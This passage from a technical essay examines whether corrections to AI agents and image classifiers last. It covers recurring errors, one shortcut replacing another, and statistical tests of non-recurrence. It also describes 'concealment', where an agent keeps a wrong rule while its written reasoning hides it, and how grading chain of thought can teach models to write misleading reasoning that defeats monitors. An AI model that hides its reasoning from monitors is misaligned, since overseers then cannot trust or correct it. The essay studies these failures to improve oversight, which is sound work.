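where $A$ has few rows and $B$ has few columns. In Self-Direction, $A$ is fixed as well, and $B$ starts at zero, so the add-on has no effect until training changes it. If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns and $B$ has a single column, training adjusts 5,000 numbers instead of 25 million. An add-on for Qwen3.6-27B, the main model in the study, takes up about 85 megabytes, and training it takes about a minute and a half on a powerful graphics processor, once the examples exist.

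To find out whether the lessons last, Kansal and colleagues took 185 tasks that the agent had previously failed and had it face each one three more times. They did the same with the unmodified agent. Both had up to two full attempts at every encounter. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| Earlier mistakes solved | Unmodified agent | With Self-Direction |
|---|---|---|
| At the first encounter | 42 | 52 |
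| At the first two | 22 | 40 |
| At all three | 18 (9.7%) | 35 (18.9%) |
| Share of first successes that held through the third | 42.9% | 67.3% |

The last row is the best evidence that the add-ons help the agent retain a lesson. The unmodified agent solved nearly as many tasks the first time, but more than half of those successes did not last, as one would expect from lucky retries. With Self-Direction, two thirds lasted. Even so, the agent failed at least once on 150 of the 185 tasks.

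The improvement is also uneven across benchmarks. Of the 17 additional tasks solved at all three encounters, 13 came from GAIA, three from Claw-Eval (office workflows with simulated email, calendars and business services) and one from Terminal-Bench (work at a computer's command line). GAIA's grader checks only a short final answer, not how the agent reached it. Some of the lasting gains may therefore be right answers from wrong reasoning, and nobody inspected the reasoning.

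Lessons partly carried over to new tasks. The researchers trained 28 add-ons on failed questions from GAIA's easiest level, then tested the agent on 86 harder ones. The add-ons raised its accuracy from 40.7% to 51.2%, while a second attempt without them raised it to 43%.

Two features of the design limit what a stored lesson can prevent. In normal operation, the original model attempts every task first, and the harness looks for a lesson only if that attempt fails. This protects the model's other abilities, but the expenses agent would still use the wrong rate at first and recover on the retry. The harness also chooses lessons by comparing task descriptions, not kinds of error. It might therefore miss the lesson from an expense claim when the same currency mistake occurs in an invoice, or choose the wrong lesson because two tasks look similar. The agent performed worse with a mismatched add-on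 than with none.

### What a lucky success teaches

Suppose the exchange rate on the day of purchase happens to equal today's. The expenses agent uses the wrong rule but gets the correct total, and the employee approves the claim. Self-Direction starts only when something reports a failure, so this claim produces no lesson. Even if the agent already has an add-on with the right rule, the harness doesn't load it, because the first attempt succeeded.

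A memory that collects successes could make things worse by storing the faulty reasoning as an example to follow. *Synapse* and *AWM*, two earlier memory methods, store only successful runs, according to *ReasoningBank* (2025). ReasoningBank also learns from failures, which raised its score on simulated shopping tasks from 46.5 to 49.7, but a language model decides which runs count as successes. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's method selects runs by outcome and uses them in the guidance that tells an agent what to imitate. Its flag for harmful rules also depends on outcomes, so it would miss a bad rule that usually happens to produce good outcomes.

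Some systems examine failures much more closely than successes. Under the instructions in *Trace2Skill* (2026), a model analysing a failed run must trace the failure to a particular decision, make a minimal fix and check that the fix works. A model analysing a successful run must identify general patterns of behaviour that contributed to the right answer, but the abbreviated instructions for this task include no comparable test of whether a behaviour did contribute.

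The way these systems choose their lessons suggests that such a memory will teach an agent to repeat a flawed method. Neither Kansal and colleagues nor Wang, Panaganti and Zhou measured this, but several results make it plausible.

In Gumaan's experiment, the models saw the spoiled call with an error message, a neutral message, or a false report that it had worked. The false report is close to what a model would see after a flawed step succeeded by luck. The log-probability of writing the call again rose by an average of 16.6 with the false report and 17.4 with an error message, so these models were about as likely to copy a bad step from their context whether it seemed to have failed or succeeded. For a larger model that does learn from error messages, a success message would remove the only warning, though Gumaan did not test such a model.

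*Hippo* (2026) reports the closest case in an agent's long-term memory. An agent had to list the software repositories with more than 100 stars that a user had contributed to. The official answer was "N/A". The program that wrote the agent's lessons had access to this answer, and it stored the advice to return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold, but no sound procedure for checking whether any did. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved this advice and answered "N/A", although the right answers named repositories. It failed all eight attempts at each task.

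In a later version, the researchers excluded lucky successes from the material for lessons and hid the official answer from the program. The new lesson was to open the user's own projects, sort them by stars and verify the counts, and the agent solved the same three tasks in all eight attempts. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from excluding the lucky successes.

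Sometimes nobody can tell why a run succeeded. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) concerns agents that control a robot. In four of seven successful practice runs at putting a pen in a holder, the success signal came during a small late adjustment, when the pen already seemed to be standing in place. The agent stored a lesson recommending the adjustment, with a caveat that it might not have caused the success. The agent then succeeded in 5 of 20 tests. On another task, tightening a nut, it closely followed positions saved from good runs in all 14 of its successes and all 6 of its failures, so following them was not enough to ensure success.

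Learning more from failures helps an agent, but if it also learns from successes, it still stores lucky ones as good examples. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), agents on two sets of tasks did better with lessons from failed runs alone than with lessons from successful runs alone, and best with both. Failures may simply carry more information, whether or not the reasoning behind the successes was sound. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) lists accidental successes among the known sources of misleading memories and cites a proposal to attach a verifier's signals to stored runs so that the system can decide which ones to reuse.

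Another way to catch a lucky success is to grade the whole run. Claw-Eval's grader examines the agent's tool calls, the logs of the simulated services and the files the agent produced, and a language model judges part of the result. An agent can fail a task because of its actions even when its final message looks right. A claim that used the wrong exchange rate could therefore count as a failure despite its correct total, and Self-Direction could learn from it. Kansal and colleagues used the grader this way, and average success on Claw-Eval rose from 64.4% to 73.3%, but they don't report how many of the failures had a correct final result.

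Such a grader needs access to the logs and a clear description of what the agent should have done, and its judging model can miss flaws for the reasons in section three. Self-Direction also accepts user reports. Most employees see only the finished claim, but one who opens the calculation and objects to the exchange rate could start a lesson even when the total is right.

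## Does the error stay away, or does another take its place?

Suppose the expenses agent from section eight appears to stop using today's exchange rate after a correction. The correction may still fail in three ways. The agent may go back to today's rate a month later (recurrence). It may switch to the average rate for the month, another wrong rule that usually gives nearly the right total (substitution). Or it may keep using today's rate while its written reasoning mentions only the day of purchase (concealment). An employee who checks a few totals could miss all three, and one who reads the reasoning could still miss concealment.

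### Correcting one shortcut among several

Much of the early work on correcting shortcuts used data with a single known shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when there are two. Each picture in their dataset, UrbanCars, shows a car against a background, with an object beside it. The model has to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the car type in 95% of the training pictures, and so does the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). Both cues mislead in only about 20 of the 8,000 training pictures.

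The accuracies below are calculated from the differences the study reports. "Balanced" means the researchers kept only a subset of the pictures, chosen so that the named cue no longer predicts the type of car.

| Training | Usual mix of pictures | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 51.6% | 91.8% | 10.1% |
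| Balanced for the object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Balanced for the background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Balanced for both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Balancing for the object stopped a misleading object from lowering accuracy, but accuracy with a misleading background fell from 82.3% to 32.9%. Some of that fall is probably due to the loss of data, since this kind of balancing leaves only about 800 pictures. But a method that kept all the pictures and gave more weight to the groups with the worst results also lowered the figure, to 64.3%. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training picture into another and is meant only to improve accuracy, had a similar side effect.

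Other methods try to find the shortcut without labels, by looking at what a partly trained model has learned. One of these, EIIL, corrected a different shortcut depending on how long that model had been trained. With a model trained for one pass through the data, EIIL cut the loss due to a misleading background from 15.3 points to 4.2 but raised the loss due to a misleading object from 11.2 to 24.7. With a model trained for two passes, the loss was 21.5 points for the background and 6.8 for the object. The network had learned the background first and the object slightly later, so EIIL mostly detected the cue that was dominant at the time.

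Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on all the test pictures, a common classifier's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training the last layer on randomly watermarked pictures removed most of this loss and hardly changed reliance on backgrounds. Training with altered textures seemed to make the watermark problem worse, because the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons rose from 30 points to 36. But there are only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the difference is three pictures. Substitution was therefore much weaker on natural photographs than on UrbanCars.

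The last row of the table is Li and colleagues' own remedy. It trains a separate last layer against each shortcut, and another layer that estimates how much weight each of those layers should get for a given picture. This worked well for both cues, but someone has to know which shortcuts exist. Having a language model name them may not be enough. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports that methods that do this performed worse on data with several shortcuts than a simple classifier with no correction, even when they were given the shortcuts' true names.

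### Where the second shortcut comes from

It is tempting to conclude that a model deprived of one shortcut learns to lean harder on another. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that the same results can appear when reliance on the second shortcut has not grown at all. In his simplified linear model, each cue has a strength

$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is how often the cue agrees with the label in training. A cue that agrees 73% of the time has a strength of about 1, and one that agrees 88% of the time has a strength of about 2. When the proper evidence points the right way, the model's margin in favour of the right answer is

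$$M = s_{\text{proper}} + \sum_{\text{agreeing}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j.$$

The sums cover only the shortcuts that nobody has corrected. The model is right when $M$ is positive.

Suppose the shape of the car has a strength of 1.5, the background 2 and the object 1:

| Picture | No correction | Object corrected | Background corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
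| Only the background misleads | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the object misleads | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both mislead | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Correcting the object turns the second row from right to wrong. The background's strength is still 2, but the object no longer helps outweigh it. The bottom row, the worst case, improves with every correction. Correcting the background alone makes every row positive, because the car's shape then outweighs the one remaining shortcut.

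The UrbanCars results from balancing fit this account quite well. If balancing for the object removes its influence, pictures in which only the background misleads should be as hard as those in which both cues mislead, and the accuracies were 32.9% and 30.7%. After balancing for the background, accuracy was 56.2% when only the object misled and 56.8% when both cues did. Both kinds of balancing also raised accuracy when both cues mislead. CutMix, by contrast, lowered that accuracy from 28.4% to 10.1%, so it does seem to have increased reliance on the background.

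Alavi also tested the prediction on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomising the background in training raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Correcting both shortcuts raised accuracy on the worst group to 98.2%. A harder test used pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts. Correcting four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only some of the other four were misleading.

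An error that appears after a correction may be an old one that the corrected error was hiding. A developer can therefore search for it before making the correction as well as after.

### Strong shortcuts and weak ones

The same formula suggests that correcting a weak shortcut should gain little, because a shortcut weaker than the proper evidence can't override that evidence alone. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, measured how the benefit of correction depends on the shortcut's strength. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits and two kinds of medical image. In the main experiment, the shortcut matched the label in 95% of training pictures. They then tested the classifiers on pictures with this relation reversed.

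The scores are the probability, in percent, that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50 is no better than chance. "Rebalancing" shows the rare combinations of label and shortcut more often in training. "Separation" splits the network's internal features into one part for the diagnosis and one for the shortcut, and penalises any statistical dependence between the two.

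| | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0–4 or 5–9 | Fluid around the lungs | Drusen (deposits under the retina) |
| Shortcut | Thick or thin strokes | Patient's sex | An artificial image filter |
| Ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Rebalancing and separation | 98 | 85 | 98 |

When Müller and Berens varied the strength of the shortcut, the digit classifiers gained almost nothing from correction until the match reached about 85%. At 95%, most methods gained 5 to 10 points, and at 98% the best gained 25 to 30. On the retinal scans, gains appeared around 90 to 93% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70 to 85%.

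The X-ray task was also the hardest of the three. Alavi's formula offers a plausible explanation, which Müller and Berens did not test, that a weaker shortcut can outweigh the proper evidence when that evidence is weak. Whether or not this is correct, a method that gains nothing on mildly biased data may still work well on badly biased data, and a large gain on a benchmark with a 95% match may not carry over to a hospital whose records contain a much weaker match.

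The benchmark measured reliance on one known shortcut in each collection. Müller and Berens, citing a study of COVID-19 X-rays by DeGrave and colleagues, point out that a model may have several redundant shortcuts and shift to another when someone removes the first. The benchmark scores can't rule this out.

### Shortcuts that stay in the network

A correction can also stop a model from using a shortcut without removing the shortcut from the network. In an image classifier, the earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer weighs those features to reach a decision. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) kept the earlier layers of trained networks unchanged and replaced the last layer with a new one, trained on a small set of pictures in which the shortcut did not predict the label.

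On the waterbirds and landbirds from section one, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both.

Last-layer retraining succeeds when the network has already learned the proper features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but 94% on pictures of the same kinds of bird against plain grey. Retraining fails when the earlier layers lack the proper features. In Alavi's tests, it reached 95.7% on bird photographs with a network first trained on a large general collection, but only 19.0%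 with a network trained from scratch on pictures of cats and dogs with four strong shortcuts.

Since the earlier layers don't change, they still compute the features of the background. Müller and Berens show that rebalancing can similarly leave a shortcut behind. They tried to detect the shortcut from the features meant for the diagnosis, by taking a majority vote among the 30 most similar pictures. On the retinal scans, they correctly identified whether the filter was present 84% of the time after ordinary training and 80% after rebalancing, where chance is 50%. With separation added, accuracy fell to 55%.

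Information that the model doesn't use does no immediate harm. On the X-rays with the reversed relation, rebalancing alone scored 84 and the version with separation scored 85, although the patient's sex was much easier to read from the features after rebalancing alone (67% against 54%). But the unused information could cause harm if someone trains the model again. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that further training can't distinguish the part of a signal that causes success on a task from a part that is only correlated with it. If the new data contain the old correlation, the last layer can start using the background features again.

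An older comparison reported by Kirichenko and colleagues shows how this can happen. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture. When shape and texture conflicted, one such network classified objects by shape 21.4% of the time. Adding pictures with altered textures to the training data raised this to 34.7%. Another network, given the same mixed training and then further training on ordinary pictures, used shape only 20.5% of the time. It still did better than the first network on several other tests, so probably its earlier layers had kept some of what they had learned while its last layer had gone back to relying on texture.

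That result covers one network and a general preference for texture, not a specific shortcut that someone had found and corrected. Researchers don't seem to have run a direct test in 2025 or 2026, which would mean correcting a model by retraining its last layer, training it further and measuring the old shortcut's influence again. Permanently switching off the unwanted features gives more protection because they stay off during further training, as with the profession classifier in section seven.

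### Whether to grade the chain of thought

Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing, so developers disagree about whether to grade the chain of thought.

The researchers discussed in section six reward sound steps because feedback on the final answer alone can't favour a sound solution over one that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. In mathematics, the user also wants the written argument, so a proof with a gap is bad even if the theorem is true.

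OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Its post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that reading the chain of thought has helped the company detect misaligned behaviour in training and in use, and that rewards based on that text might teach models to write misleading reasoning. OpenAI has also been expanding this monitoring, so it would lose more if the text became uninformative.

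OpenAI accidentally broke its own rule by letting graders see the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. It presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. Grading the chain of thought therefore risks damaging monitoring but will not necessarily do so. However, accidental grading in some training runs is weak evidence about what deliberate grading throughout training would do.

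Both positions can hold when a model writes two texts, a chain of thought and a separate solution for the user. A developer can grade the steps of the solution and leave the chain of thought ungraded for a monitor to read. Because the same model writes both, the developer would still have to check that habits learned in one do not carry over to the other. When there is only one text, the developer has to choose what it is mainly for. The case for grading steps is stronger for a tutoring program that shows its working to pupils, while the case for reasoning that nobody has trained to look good is stronger for an agent with access to important systems.

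### A test of non-recurrence

For the reasons above, reading the reasoning can't establish that an error has gone, so a test has to rely mainly on what the system does in new cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For the expenses agent, these are claims where the rate on the day of purchase was clearly different from today's. Ordinary cases can hide the problem. Müller and Berens' uncorrected classifier for retinal scans scored 99 on the original test pictures, none of which had the filter, but 74 when the relation between filter and diagnosis was reversed.

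A test for several suspected cues should cover their combinations, because one cue can mask another. Two cues that can each point to the right or wrong answer give four kinds of case, and four cues give sixteen. Separate results for each kind are more useful than the average. On UrbanCars, for example, the model balanced for the object was still right 93.1% of the time on the usual mix.

If the test also judges the reasoning, it should use a checker that played no part in training, since the model may have kept flaws that the training checker misses (see section six). The corrections also need an independent check. Alavi simulated a program that makes altered copies of the bird pictures and occasionally changes the bird while keeping the old label. With only the background corrected, a 5% share of these faulty copies lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. In his full method, an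 audit of 50 copies of each type caught the faulty type and kept accuracy at 98.2%, compared with 85.6% without the audit.

The system should also meet each case several times, in separate sessions, to rule out the lucky retries seen in section eight.

A search for substitutes then changes other parts of each case, one at a time, to see whether they affect the decision. Checking only whether the answer changes is not sensitive enough. With Alavi's eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the answer, because the other seven together outweighed it. A search based on changed answers found no shortcut in three of five runs, while one that measured how far the model's score moved found all eight. Even this search covers only the changes that somebody thought to try. Two explanations of the same training data can differ on which feature is reliable, so no amount of that data can show which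 explanation is right without outside knowledge.

Finally, the test needs repeating after any further training and, for an agent, after changes to its notes or tools. The test cases must stay out of the training data, or the model may pass later only because it has learned those cases.

### What a hundred clean trials allow

Suppose the corrected agent goes through 100 such cases without repeating the error. If the true rate of recurrence is $r$ and the trials are independent, the probability of no recurrence in $n$ trials is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

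$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 100$, this gives 2.95%. A system with no recurrence in 100 trials could still repeat the error in about 3% of cases, or about 300 times in 10,000 decisions of the same kind.

| Trials without recurrence | Highest compatible rate | In 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 582 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
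| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same result for all but the smallest tests. Alavi's audit used this kind of bound to put the rate of faulty copies at no more than 5.8% for the types it kept, which is what the exact formula gives for 50 copies with no fault.

These figures assume that the trials are independent and that the test detects every recurrence. A hundred rewordings of one expense claim are closer to one trial than to a hundred. If a monitor has to find the error in the reasoning and catches only half the cases, roughly as the monitors in section three did with flawed positives, 100 trials with no detected recurrence are compatible with a recurrence rate of about 6%.

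A run without the error is also weak evidence that the correction worked if the error was rare to begin with. An error that occurred in 2% of cases before the correction would be absent from 100 trials about 13% of the time even if the correction had done nothing. Evaluators should therefore run the uncorrected system on the same cases for comparison.

The 3% recurrence rate applies only to the kind of decision tested. If the two exchange rates differ enough to matter in 5% of real claims, that is 500 out of every 10,000, and a 3% recurrence rate would produce about 15 wrong totals. The agent could also use the wrong exchange rate in some of the other 9,500 claims and still get the totals right.
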